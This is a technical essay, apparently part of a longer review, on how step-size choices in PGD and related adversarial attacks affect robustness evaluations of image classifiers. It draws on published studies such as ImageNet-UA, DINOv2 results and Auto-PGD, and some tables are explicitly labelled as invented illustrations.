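
A model's confidence can change its gradients without changing a single prediction. A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gives the correct label. With two classes, its gradient with respect to the input is

∇ₓL = (1 − p) · ∇ₓ(z_wrong − z_correct)

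where z_wrong and z_correct are the two logits. As p approaches 1, the first factor approaches 0 and the gradient vanishes.

Suppose that the correct label's logit leads by 2, which makes 1 − p about 0.12. Multiplying every logit by ten does not change which label the model chooses for any image, so its true adversarial accuracy stays the same. But the lead grows to 20, and the gradient becomes almost six million times smaller. An attack that moves by α times the raw gradient would then need a step size almost six million times larger to make the same first move.

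Taking sign steps or scaling the gradient to length one avoids this problem in exact arithmetic, because multiplying a gradient by a positive number changes neither its signs nor its direction. But in the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use, 1 − p rounds to exactly 0 once the correct label leads by about 17. The attack then loses part or all of its direction, and no step size can restore it.

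The margin loss avoids the very small gradients that cross-entropy produces on confident models. It is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, so its gradient has no factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) found that the two losses did equally well on most models and that the margin loss was slightly better on some. An evaluator who finds that no step size works on a very confident model should try the margin loss before extending the grid.

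### Architecture and activation functions

Between its layers, a network applies an activation function to each number, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The logits of a ReLU network are therefore made up of linear pieces joined at sharp edges. Their curvature is exactly zero except at those edges, where all the bending happens.

A short step may stay on one piece, while a long one may cross many edges, so an attack is affected by the curvature over a distance comparable to its step. For this reason, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured curvature by comparing gradients at points a small but finite distance apart.

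Other activation functions, such as GeLU and SiLU, bend smoothly. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports a controlled comparison on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The researchers took a ResNet-50 and made versions that differed only in their activation function. They then trained each version either adversarially or with a penalty on large input gradients, which uses no adversarial images. Accuracy under AutoAttack, the set of attacks that Croce and Hein built around a self-adjusting PGD, was as follows for a budget of 4/255:

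| Training | ReLU | GeLU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 31.60% | 32.64% | 33.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 6.82% | 30.00% | 30.58% |

Under adversarial training, the choice of activation function made a difference of less than two points, but under the gradient penalty, the defence worked only with some activation functions. The researchers attribute this to ReLU's edges, where the gradient jumps and the penalty gives training no reliable direction. An attack that steps across those edges encounters the same jumps. Smooth networks plausibly tolerate longer steps, but the comparison measured robustness and did not search for the best step sizes.

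### The training optimiser

The training optimiser can influence how smooth the loss is because it affects which weights training settles on. With a high learning rate, training tends to leave narrow valleys of the training loss and end in flatter ones. These valleys are flat with respect to changes in the weights, whereas an attack changes the input. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) varied the learning rate and found that networks that were flatter with respect to their weights also tended to be smoother with respect to their inputs.

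They then tested how this affects robustness. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with SGD and no adversarial training, using learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.4. They also varied momentum, batch size and weight decay, which keeps weights small. Two attacks followed, each on 1,000 test images with a budget of 8/255. One computed adversarial images on ten other networks and transferred them to the target. The other was Square Attack, which tries random square patches on the target and keeps those that help, with at most 500 queries per image. For single networks, the results at two of the learning rates were:

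| Learning rate | No attack | Transferred images | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |

The lower learning rate made the network harder to fool with transferred images but easier to fool with queries. Zimmer and Karame attribute both effects to the network being less smooth. On a less smooth network, perturbations computed on smoother substitutes point in the wrong direction, but misclassified images also lie closer to the original, where a search that queries the network directly can find them.

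Neither attack takes gradient steps on the target, so the study measures black-box robustness and contains no evidence about the best α. If a lower learning rate makes the loss more curved, a white-box attack may need shorter steps, but the study did not test this. The networks were also not adversarially trained, and adversarial training might outweigh the effect of the learning rate.

Zimmer and Karame cite earlier work in which the training optimiser and architecture had only a minimal effect on robustness. This does not settle the question about step sizes either, because models A and B need different steps even though they are equally vulnerable (each has an error within the budget).

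The gradient-penalty experiments show a stronger dependence on the training optimiser and learning rate. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* reports that Adam and a very low initial learning rate were extremely important. Performance crashed with a non-adaptive optimiser or too high a learning rate, even on smooth networks. For some defences, changing the training optimiser can therefore produce a very different model to attack.

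### A step size belongs to an attack optimiser

A step size α is meaningful only if the evaluator also names the rule that uses it. The table compares five rules, where g is the gradient and m is a running average of past gradients. The momentum attack scales each gradient to the same length before adding it to the average. Adam also keeps a running average, v, of squared gradients. The last column shows each rule applied to model B, with the loss −½(x − 5)² and α = 4.

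| Attack optimiser | Change in one step | Path on model B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | α · g | 8, −4, 8, −4, 8 |
| Sign | α · sign(g) | 4, 8, 4, 8, 4 |
| L2-normalised | α · g/‖g‖₂ | 4, 8, 4, 8, 4 |
| Momentum with sign | α · sign(m) | 4, 8, 8, 4, 8 |
| Adam | α · m/√v | 4, 7.2, 8, 7.8, 6.8 |

The momentum attack keeps 0.9 of its old average at each step, and Adam uses its standard settings. All five miss the errors between 4.5 and 5.5, but one more step would take Adam to 5.4, where it would succeed. Adam's first step always has the same length as a sign step. Its later steps become shorter as it moves back and forth across the peak, because gradients with opposite signs partly cancel in the average.

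Sign and L2-normalised steps are identical here only because the image has one pixel. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L2-normalised step is 55 times shorter in the L2 norm than a sign step with the same α, and most of its length comes from the pixels with the largest gradients. Sign steps can also go in only a limited number of directions. With two pixels, there are eight, at multiples of 45 degrees. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a single sign step taken near a corner of the allowed region may leave that region.

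The difference matters most for pixels with almost no gradient. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* found a cluster of gradient entries between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁹, mostly in the green channel, in an adversarially trained transformer (a network type that splits the image into patches). A sign step moves such a pixel by the full α, like any other pixel, while an L2-normalised step hardly moves it. Adam normally adds 10⁻⁸ to √v to avoid dividing by zero, so its first step would move the pixel by less than a tenth of α. An architecture or training method that changes the spread of gradient sizes will therefore affect these optimisers differently, even with α held fixed.

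By 2019, Gowal and colleagues had concluded from experience that no single setting suits every model. They found that the popular choice, sign steps of about ε/10 with cross-entropy, was "always" sub-optimal on the models they had tested over the previous year, which covered four image datasets and several architectures. Adam gave the most consistent results and was less sensitive to the step size, though sign steps were more efficient on some models, such as those with saturating activations like the sigmoid. A saturated sigmoid is nearly flat and produces tiny gradients, which may be why sign steps, which ignore gradient size, did better there.

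They started with Adam, the margin loss and a step size of 0.1, which they divided by 10 halfway through the attack and again at three quarters. They stressed that these values need tuning for each case. A tuned PGD attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network to 88.21%, about one percentage point below the original paper's figure for 20 restarts. They did not publish the comparisons behind their general advice, and because they changed the optimiser, loss and schedule together, the contribution of each is unknown.

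Attacks that use Adam still need tuning. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) found that the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses Adam, lost almost half its performance when its learning rate was ten times too large or too small. PGD was less sensitive, but it also weakened considerably when the rate was too small. This seems to contradict Gowal and colleagues, but the Carlini–Wagner attack also has a different objective, which is to find the smallest change that causes an error. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the optimiser.

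### Sign steps that shrink

Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, explain why sign attacks have trouble settling on a peak. For a pixel with gradient gᵢ, a sign step can be rewritten as

α · sign(gᵢ) = (α/|gᵢ|) · gᵢ

A signed gradient step moves each pixel by α regardless of the size of its gradient gᵢ, so it is equivalent to an ordinary gradient step with multiplier α/|gᵢ|. Near a smooth peak, the gradient approaches zero and the multiplier grows without limit. If gᵢ falls from 0.1 to 0.001, for example, the multiplier becomes 100 times larger. This follows from the algebra and holds for any model, but how much the fixed step size harms the attack depends on the width of the region around the peak where the model errs.

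An attack with shrinking steps can work on models whose best fixed step sizes differ. If the attack on the invented models starts with a step of 4 and halves it each time, it visits 4, 6 and 5 on model B and breaks it at the third step. On model A it visits 4, 6, 7 and 7.5 and breaks it at the fourth. The first step still has to be long enough, because the halving steps never add up to more than twice its length. With a first step of 1, the attack would fail on both models.

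Tao and colleagues shrink the steps separately for each pixel, using a multiplier that can never rise. They prove that, if the loss is concave, using momentum and an overall step size that falls as 1/√t at step t keeps the average loss shortfall after T steps at most proportional to 1/√T. They defend the concavity assumption on the grounds that a successful attack raises the loss within a small region, but a loss can rise without being concave. Measurements by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues cast further doubt on the assumption. After adversarial training, the gradient pointed largely along the direction of the loss's greatest curvature, and their analysis treats this curvature as upward.

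The experiments mostly test attack images on networks other than the one they were computed on. In the most striking result, images made with ordinary sign steps on a ResNet-50 fooled Inception-v3 37.1% of the time after two iterations but only 15.5% after twenty. Overshooting may be part of the reason, but the images may also have become too specific to the ResNet-50. Overshooting is a less obvious explanation under the paper's standard rule for these attacks, α = ε/T, because the 20-step attack would have used steps a tenth as long as those of the two-step attack.

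With ten iterations, the shrinking steps raised a momentum attack's success on Inception-v3 from 36.3% to 41.3%. On the ResNet-50 itself, both versions succeeded on every image, so the test could not show which was the stronger white-box attack. Tao and colleagues still tuned the method for their experiments, setting the overall step size to a constant, γε/T, and choosing γ between 2 and 4 by grid search.

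## Measuring what a borrowed step size costs on another model

A borrowed step size can fail completely on an invented model, but on a real network it may overstate accuracy under attack by several percentage points or by almost nothing. An evaluator can measure this by attacking the new model with the borrowed step size and with a full range of others. The excess accuracy is the model's accuracy under attack with the borrowed step size minus its accuracy with the most effective one.

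Let f be the new model, α₀ the step size chosen on the tuning model, and A(α; f) the adversarial accuracy of f under PGD with step size α. Then

E(f) = A(α₀; f) − min over α of A(α; f)

If the borrowed step size leaves 48% accuracy and the best one leaves 45%, the excess accuracy E is 3 points. Both accuracies have to be measured with the same budget, loss, attack optimiser, number of steps, restarts and test inputs, or the difference will include the effects of those choices. E is zero by definition on the tuning model, and it is zero or more on any other model as long as the grid includes α₀. Adding step sizes to the grid can raise E but not lower it.

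A bad step size is only one reason why an attack may overstate a model's robustness. With R(f) as the true adversarial accuracy,

A(α₀; f) − R(f) = E(f) + [ min over α of A(α; f) − R(f) ]

The left-hand side is the whole overstatement. The bracketed term is the part that would remain after a perfect search for a step size. It is never negative, so E is a lower bound on the overstatement. A model with masked gradients can have an excess accuracy of zero because the attack fails at every step size.

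Dividing E by A(α₀; f) also helps, because it gives the excess as a share of the inputs that survived the borrowed attack. An excess of three points is about 6% of the survivors when A(α₀; f) is 48%, but half of them when it is 6%.

On the classifier that Carmon and colleagues searched, a borrowed step size of 0.005 would have given an excess accuracy of 0.5 points at 20 steps but only 0.1 at 60. A borrowed step size of 0.02 would have given no excess at 20 steps and 0.3 points at 60. Excess accuracy therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the number of steps.

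### Testing every setting on every model

One tuning model and one target give only one value of E, which may not be typical. A better test is to tune the attack on each of several models and run every chosen setting on all of them. If the models share one grid of step sizes, this needs no extra attack runs, because tuning already measures each model's accuracy at every step size.

The following numbers are invented. They describe two architectures, each trained with two training optimisers, under an L∞ budget of 8/255.

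| Model (invented data) | α = 0.5/255 | α = 1/255 | α = 2/255 | α = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, SGD | 52.0% | 51.0% | 50.4% | **50.0%** |
| ResNet, Adam | 50.5% | 49.4% | **49.0%** | 49.3% |
| Transformer, SGD | 52.6% | **52.0%** | 52.3% | 54.0% |
| Transformer, Adam | **50.0%** | 50.3% | 51.5% | 55.0% |

The lowest accuracy for each model is in bold. Subtracting it from the rest of the row gives the excess accuracies, arranged below by tuning model:

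| Tuning model | On ResNet, SGD | On ResNet, Adam | On transformer, SGD | On transformer, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, SGD | 0 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| ResNet, Adam | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Transformer, SGD | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Transformer, Adam | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

The diagonal is zero, and each other entry is the penalty for borrowing a step size. In the first row, the penalty is 0.3 points when only the training optimiser changes and 2.0 when only the architecture changes. When both change, it is 5.0, far more than the 2.3 points the separate penalties add up to. An evaluator who compared only the ResNet trained with SGD and the transformer trained with Adam would find the 5.0-point penalty but could not tell what caused it.

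The penalty also depends on which of the two models is used for tuning. It is only 2.0 points when a step size tuned on the transformer trained with Adam is used on the ResNet trained with SGD. One model in a pair can therefore be a much better source of settings than the other.

In a real test, the models compared should differ in only one respect. To isolate the training optimiser, the evaluator trains the same architecture on the same data, with the same attack during training, and changes only the optimiser and its learning rate. To isolate the architecture, the evaluator keeps the training procedure and changes the network. Some combinations, such as the gradient penalty with non-adaptive optimisers, may not train well, and the evaluator can learn little about step sizes from a badly trained model.

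Two networks with the same architecture and training procedure will still differ somewhat, because their initial weights and the order of their training data are random. The evaluator therefore needs at least two training runs for each combination of architecture and training procedure. If a step size tuned on one run loses 0.4 points on the other, a loss of 0.5 points on a different architecture is no evidence that architecture matters.

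Measured excess accuracy also tends to be slightly too high, because a search favours step sizes that happened to work well on the images used to select them. Choosing each model's best step size on one half of the inputs and calculating E on the other half corrects this. E can then be negative, and values scattered around zero show that the step size makes no real difference.

The two attacks run on the same images, so the evaluator should compare them image by image. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a study of attacks that alter only a few pixels, does this with McNemar's test, which counts only the images that exactly one attack breaks. If neither attack is better, each of these images is equally likely to fall to either one. Suppose the new model's best step size breaks 1,000 images at a rate one percentage point higher than the borrowed one. That gap could come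 from 10 images that only the best step size broke and none that only the borrowed one broke. If the attacks were equally good, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be about 0.002. The same gap could come from counts of 60 and 50, for which the probability would be about 0.39.

### ImageNet-UA and DINOv2

The best-documented warning about shared step sizes comes from the 2023 version of ImageNet-UA. Kang and colleagues test classifiers against eight main attacks, which add effects such as wood grain, snow or coloured polygons to an image, or otherwise distort it. Each attack uses PGD to adjust the hidden variables that control its effect, such as the inputs to the waves that draw the rings in wood grain. A model's overall score, UA2, is its average accuracy under the eight attacks.

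Kang and colleagues swept over step sizes to find the most effective one for each attack, then published a single value per attack for every model and all three budgets. They do not name the model or models they used for the sweeps, either there or in a July 2023 version of the paper that gives the same step sizes. The instructions for the original benchmark's code tell users to enter a step size themselves and do not describe a sweep.

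The published values suggest that the best step size does not always carry over. Kang and colleagues list settings for 20 attacks, including ordinary PGD, on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and 11 of the 20 have different step sizes on the two datasets. The wood-grain attack uses the same three budgets on both, but its step size is eight times larger on ImageNet (0.005) than on CIFAR-10 (0.000625). The datasets also differ in image size, so these differences may not be due to the models alone. The values could also differ by chance if accuracy hardly depends on the step size, and the paper does not report the sweep accuracies needed to check this.

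For ordinary L∞ PGD on ImageNet, the chosen setting was 50 steps of 0.004 (about 1/255). Kang and colleagues compared this attack with APGD, which shortens its steps during the run, on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and on DINOv2, a transformer trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images without adversarial training. The table gives the accuracy of the ResNet-50 and of the large version of DINOv2.

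| Budget | Attack | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | DINOv2 ViT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD | 46.8% | 16.7% |
| 2/255 | APGD, same loss | 46.2% | 1.0% |
| 2/255 | APGD, with targeted runs added | 43.6% | 0.0% |
| 4/255 | PGD | 38.9% | 15.3% |
| 4/255 | APGD, same loss | 37.9% | 0.8% |
| 4/255 | APGD, with targeted runs added | 33.8% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | PGD | 23.9% | 14.4% |
| 8/255 | APGD, same loss | 22.6% | 0.7% |
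| 8/255 | APGD, with targeted runs added | 18.4% | 0.0% |

(A summary table in the same paper lists DINOv2 at 27.7% under PGD with a budget of 4/255. That is its average score on the eight main attacks, so the entry is probably a slip.)

At 4/255, switching from PGD to APGD with the same loss lowers the ResNet-50's accuracy by one point and DINOv2's by 14.5 points. Of the images that survived PGD, APGD breaks under 3% on the ResNet-50 and about 95% on DINOv2. An evaluator who checked PGD only on the ResNet-50 would have concluded it was nearly as strong as APGD.

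Even without the other attacks, the PGD results for DINOv2 give reason to doubt PGD. Quadrupling the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 cuts the ResNet-50's accuracy by almost half, but DINOv2's only from 16.7% to 14.4%. The targeted attacks broke every image at 2/255, and any change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255. Every image that PGD failed to break at 8/255 therefore had an adversarial version within a quarter of that budget.

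At 4/255 the true adversarial accuracy of DINOv2 is therefore zero, to the precision of the table, and PGD overstates it by 15.3 points. It is unknown how much of this is excess accuracy, because Kang and colleagues do not report PGD on DINOv2 at any other step size. The best fixed step size could have left an accuracy anywhere from 0% to 15.3%.

APGD also differs from PGD in more than its step size. It uses momentum and returns to the best point found so far. The paper doesn't give its number of steps or restarts, so it may have had more of either. These differences accounted for only about a point on the ResNet-50, but they could account for more on DINOv2.

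It would also help to know which model Kang and colleagues used to tune PGD's step size. If they used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the results are what we would expect from a borrowed step size that suits DINOv2 badly. But if they included DINOv2 in the sweep, the step size may already have been close to the best fixed value for it, and the gap would then come mainly from APGD's other features.

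The steps were long enough to use the whole budget, since 50 steps of 0.004 add up to more than six times the largest budget. They may have been too long, causing the attack to jump over small regions where the model makes errors. Because the step was about 1/255 at every budget, the attack would keep jumping over them as the budget grew, which fits the nearly constant accuracy.

Vanishing gradients could also explain it, because an attack with no direction to follow gains nothing from a larger budget. But APGD used the same loss and broke nearly all the images that PGD missed. Unless the two programs computed the loss differently, the gradients must have been usable on most of these images.

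Results on ImageNet-100, which keeps every tenth ImageNet class, point to a second problem. Kang and colleagues used DINOv2 with a newly trained final layer. At 4/255, PGD left the large version at 39.7%, APGD with the same loss left it at 17.3%, and targeted APGD left it at 0.0%. Targeted APGD aims at particular wrong labels and uses a loss based on differences between logits. The last 17.3 points disappeared only with this attack, which suggests that part of the overstatement came from the loss or the lack of a target. No choice of step size would fix either. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the same three attacks left 45.7%, 45.2% and 44.6%.

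PGD with the same setting reduced Swin-base, another transformer without adversarial training, to 0.0% at 4/255, so a step size that suits convolutional networks like the ResNet-50 doesn't fail on all transformers. DINOv2 differs from the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in architecture, size, training data and training method, so the comparison can't show which of these made PGD fail.

### What this means for DINOv2's benchmark score

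Kang and colleagues report DINOv2 as the best model on ImageNet-UA, with an average of 27.7% over the eight main attacks, compared with 25.8% for an adversarially trained ViT-base. All eight attacks use PGD with one fixed step size each, and the paper does not repeat them with APGD. DINOv2's 27.7% is therefore an upper bound, obtained with the same kind of attack that overstated its L∞ robustness by about 15 points.

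DINOv2's result under the JPEG attack is especially doubtful. This attack alters an image in the compressed form used by JPEG files, so it is the closest of the eight to an ordinary pixel attack. DINOv2 keeps 14.3% accuracy under it, close to its 15.3% under PGD. The other models without adversarial training in the paper's main table keep at most 0.2% under the JPEG attack and at most 0.5% under PGD. If a better-tuned JPEG attack reduced DINOv2's accuracy to zero, the model's average would fall to 25.9%, almost level with the adversarially trained ViT-base. A stronger attack might lower the ViT-base's score too, so this is not a corrected ranking.

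Other parts of the score, such as the result on the kaleidoscope attack, are harder to judge. This attack lays coloured polygons over the image, and even random polygons do harm. DINOv2 keeps 46.2% under the optimised version, its highest result on any of the eight attacks. In a separate test on 1,000 images, a much smaller transformer, ViT-small, kept 47.7% under random polygons but only 4.7% under optimised ones. DINOv2 may tolerate these polygons better, or the optimisation may have failed on it, leaving the polygons little more harmful than random ones.

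A simple check would be to run the attack on DINOv2 without optimisation. If accuracy were about the same either way, the optimisation would be adding almost nothing, and a search over step sizes would be the next thing to try. The paper reports unoptimised results for several models but not for DINOv2.

Randomness is unlikely to explain these large differences. Over five runs with different random seeds, the average score of two ResNet-50s had a standard deviation of at most 0.1 points. The weakness would be systematic, so repeating the same attack on DINOv2 with a few new seeds might not reveal it.

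### Settings chosen on two ResNet-50s

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, published in November 2026, allows a cleaner comparison between the models used for tuning and other models, although the tuned settings are not step sizes. Its attack can change at most k pixels, each to any colour. It starts by changing k random pixels. At every step it restores some of these to their original colours and changes others instead, keeping the new image only if it brings the model closer to an error.

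The attack uses gradients to score the pixels it might change or restore, then picks one with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the pixel's standardised score and T is the temperature. A pixel whose score is one standard deviation above average is 1.28 times as likely to be picked as an average pixel when T = 4, and 2.72 times as likely when T = 1, so the attack follows the ranking more closely at the lower temperature.

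The researchers compared nine variants on 500 ImageNet images with k = 50, using two adversarially trained ResNet-50s, one from Salman and colleagues and one from Wong and colleagues. The winning variant differed from their earlier attack in three ways. It lowered T from 4 to 1 for the pixels to restore. It kept a list of pixels it had just tried, to avoid retrying them before accepting a change. It no longer spent a quarter of its steps adjusting the colours of pixels it had already changed.

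On the images used to choose them, the new settings lowered accuracy by a further 3.2 points on Salman's model and 1.8 on Wong's. On 1,000 new images, the further drops were 2.3 and 2.8 points. The two drops add up to 5.0 points on the selection images and 5.1 on the new ones, so there is no sign that the settings overfitted to the selection images.

The table shows the gains on the new images for these two models and three others. The percentages in brackets are relative gains, meaning each gain divided by the accuracy that remained under the earlier settings.

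| Model | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Salman (tuning model) | 5.7 (22%) | 2.3 (23%) | 1.6 (35%) |
| ResNet-50, Wong (tuning model) | 3.6 (18%) | 2.8 (29%) | 1.9 (36%) |
| ResNet-18, Salman | 3.5 (25%) | 1.6 (29%) | 0.5 (28%) |
| XCiT-S12, a transformer | 0.2 (0.4%) | 1.5 (5%) | 1.5 (9%) |
| ResNet-50, no adversarial training | 0.0 (0%) | 0.9 (21%) | 0.0 (0%) |

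At 50 pixels, the earlier settings left the ResNet-18 with 5.6% accuracy and the transformer with 27.9%. The new settings lowered these by 1.6 and 1.5 points, which is 29% of the ResNet-18's remaining accuracy but only 5% of the transformer's. The relative gain on the ResNet-18 is as large as on the tuning models. This is unsurprising, since the ResNet-18 comes from the same research group as one of them and belongs to the same family of architectures.

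The gain of 0.9 points on the ResNet-50 without adversarial training is weak evidence. The new settings broke 20 images that the earlier settings missed, and missed 11 that the earlier settings broke, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Averaged over three random seeds, the gain shrinks to 0.3 points on this model but stays at 1.5 on the transformer.

On CIFAR-10 the new settings brought no measurable gain. The researchers tested both versions on 12 models in 13 configurations and found no significant difference in any configuration. Across all 13, each version broke 256 images that the other missed.

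These gains compare the chosen settings with earlier ones, not with the best settings for each model, so they are not excess accuracies. A small gain on the transformer could mean either that the settings hardly matter there, so borrowing them leads to little excess accuracy, or that the transformer needs different settings, so borrowing them leads to a lot. The researchers would have had to repeat the selection on the transformer to find out which.

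Their measurements suggest why the gains differ. On the adversarially trained ResNets, a few pixels had extremely large gradients that were poor guides to the effect of changing them, and the earlier attack kept returning to those pixels. With T = 4, 18% to 24% of its pixel choices fell in the top 1% of the ranking, compared with about 9% on the transformer and 3% to 5% on the CIFAR-10 models. The list of recently tried pixels deals with this problem, and removing it weakened the new attack by 1.1 to 2.0 points on the three adversarially trained ResNets. On the transformer, the attack was slightly stronger without the list, but only by 0.1 points.

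### One setting on seven models

Combining two sets of results from the same paper shows the effect of changing only T, the temperature for choosing which pixels to restore. Both versions below run without the list or colour adjustments. The ImageNet results use the 500 selection images and 50 pixels. The CIFAR-10 results use 2,000 images and 20 pixels, or 5 for the standard model. "Excess" is the accuracy with T = 1 minus the lower of the two accuracies.

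| Model | T = 4 | T = 1 | Excess with T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: ResNet-50, Salman (tuning model) | 10.6% | 10.0% | 0 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-50, Wong (tuning model) | 9.4% | 9.2% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10: PreAct ResNet-18, standard training | 6.2% | 6.1% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10: PreAct ResNet-18, trained for L∞ | 4.3% | 4.5% | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-18, trained for L∞ | 5.2% | 5.4% | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-18, trained for L2 | 6.3% | 6.1% | 0 |
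| CIFAR-10: PreAct ResNet-18, trained on sparse attacks | 58.4% | 62.0% | 3.6 |

On six of the seven models, the two temperatures differ by at most 0.6 points. T = 1 is better by only three images out of 500 on one tuning model and one on the other, so those runs alone would hardly justify choosing it. On the last model, T = 1 leaves accuracy 3.6 points higher, with 72 more images classified correctly.

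A test on only the first six models would have suggested that this setting carries over safely. The average excess accuracy over all seven is about 0.6 points, which also hides most of the problem. Evaluators should therefore report the excess accuracy for each model, or at least the largest value along with the average.

The last model has the same basic architecture, dataset and pixel limit as the PreAct ResNet-18 trained for L∞, where the excess is 0.2 points, so the difference probably comes more from training than from architecture. The last model was trained with a sparse attack that follows gradients closely, and its gradients became misleading. The correlation between the predicted and actual harm of restoring a pixel was −0.14 on this model, compared with about 0.65 on the two tuning models, so following the ranking more closely made the attack worse. The two models' training differed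 in the attack used and in other parts of the procedure, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training optimiser.

The full attack, with T = 1 and the list of recently tried pixels, left this model at 58.0%, the same as the earlier attack. A lower temperature did harm only when used without the list. A step size may interact with the number of steps, restarts or momentum in a similar way, so the evaluator should measure excess accuracy with the complete attack that will produce the final results.

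Evaluators also need to run each attack to the end, because a setting that makes faster progress at first can end up weaker. On Wong's model, the researchers predicted from single steps that the attack would accept 20.6% of its proposed swaps with both temperatures at 1, compared with 13.1% with both at 4. But in full runs with the list and T = 1 for restoring, the model kept 11.0% accuracy with T = 1 for new pixels and 7.8% with T = 4.

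Settings chosen on two models kept their advantage on new images, but the advantage varied greatly between models, so testing a borrowed step size on new images with only the tuning model would not be enough. The comparison doesn't show how large the effect of borrowing a step size would be, because a temperature controls which pixels the attack tries, while a step size controls how far it moves, and the paper doesn't link the two quantitatively.

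### The missing comparison

The direct evidence would be a table like the invented one above, but with the accuracy of several real models at every step size. Neither paper includes one, nor do Carmon and colleagues, whose grid covers a single model, or Gowal and colleagues. None of the four works measures how much excess accuracy the step size alone causes, or how much of that excess comes from the architecture or the training optimiser.

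Two architectures, two training optimisers and two training runs of each combination would give eight models for such a table. Testing six step sizes on each model would take 48 attacks. Carmon and colleagues needed half an hour on four graphics processors for one run of their final attack, so at that speed all 48 would take about a day. Adversarially training the eight models would probably take longer. Evaluators could save that time by using published models, but these usually differ in architecture, data and training all at once, so the table would show how much a borrowed step size weakens an attack without showing why.

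## Ways to avoid depending on one hand-picked step size

Evaluators can repeat the grid search on every model instead of reusing a step size chosen on another, but trying six step sizes takes six times the compute of trying one. Researchers have also developed attacks that shorten their steps as they run, attacks that draw step sizes at random, and automatic searches that choose the settings for each model. Another alternative they have developed is to combine several different attacks, so that one may succeed where another fails.

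### Steps that shrink during the run

Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, starts with very long steps and halves them when they stop working. The evaluator chooses only the number of steps. For an L∞ attack with budget ε, APGD works as follows:

1. It sets the step size α to 2ε, the full width of a pixel's allowed range.
2. At each step it computes the ordinary PGD update, z, and then mixes it with its previous movement:

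   xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + 0.75 · (z − xₜ) + 0.25 · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) )

3. It remembers the highest loss so far and the input that produced it.
4. At certain checkpoints it decides whether to halve α.
5. Whenever it halves α, it returns to the best input it has found and continues from there.

The formula in step 2 is a momentum rule that softens the long early steps. Suppose the budget is 8 and a pixel has stayed at +8 for two steps when its gradient changes sign. Plain PGD with α = 16 would move the pixel to −8, while APGD moves it three quarters of the way, to −4.

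The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is shorter than the one before by 3% of the run, until the intervals reach a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, APGD halves α if either of these conditions holds:

- The loss rose on fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint.
- APGD did not halve α at the last checkpoint, and it has found no new highest loss since then.

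The following example uses invented results for the first three checkpoints, with ε = 8/255 and therefore a first step size of 16/255.

| Checkpoint | Steps since the last one | Rises needed | Rises (invented) | New highest loss? | Step size afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | 15 | yes | 8/255 |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | 16 | yes | 8/255 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | 12 | no | 4/255 |

At step 22, the loss has risen 15 times, which is less than 75% of 22 (16.5), so APGD halves the step size even though it has found a new highest loss. At step 41, neither condition for halving holds. At step 57, the loss has risen on exactly 75% of the steps since step 41, which is enough to avoid halving under the first condition. An attack going round a loop of four points, with three small rises and one large fall, would produce this pattern. APGD still halves the step size under the second condition, because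 the step size did not change at step 41 and the attack has found no higher loss since then.

In a 100-step run, APGD can usefully halve the step size up to seven times, because the checkpoint at step 99 comes too late to matter. The step size can therefore fall from 2ε to ε/64, a wider range than the six-value grid described earlier covers. The checkpoints depend on the planned length, so the first 50 steps of a 100-step run can differ from a 50-step run. An evaluator who wants APGD's results for several lengths has to run it separately for each.

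APGD has no step size to choose, but it has fixed constants: the starting step, the momentum weight, the 75% threshold and the three numbers that set the checkpoints. Croce and Hein acknowledge that these could be adjusted, but they keep them the same for every model, dataset and norm, and vary only the length of the run and the step sizes of the competing attacks. On four adversarially trained models, they compared APGD runs of 25 to 1,000 steps with PGD at seven fixed step sizes from 2ε to ε/100. APGD reached a higher loss for every length of run, and nearly always a lower accuracy. These results show that one set of constants works on many models, but not that other constants would do worse. In that sense APGD also relies on borrowed settings, though people have tested them far more widely than most step sizes.

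### How much the step rule gains on published models

Croce and Hein's appendix provides part of the missing table of real models and step sizes. They attacked 43 models trained for L∞ robustness, using fixed step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, with 100 iterations and five restarts. Twenty-five of the models are CIFAR-10 classifiers with a budget of 8/255, including the network of Mądry and colleagues. On that network, ε/4 is the best of the three step sizes for plain PGD with cross-entropy.

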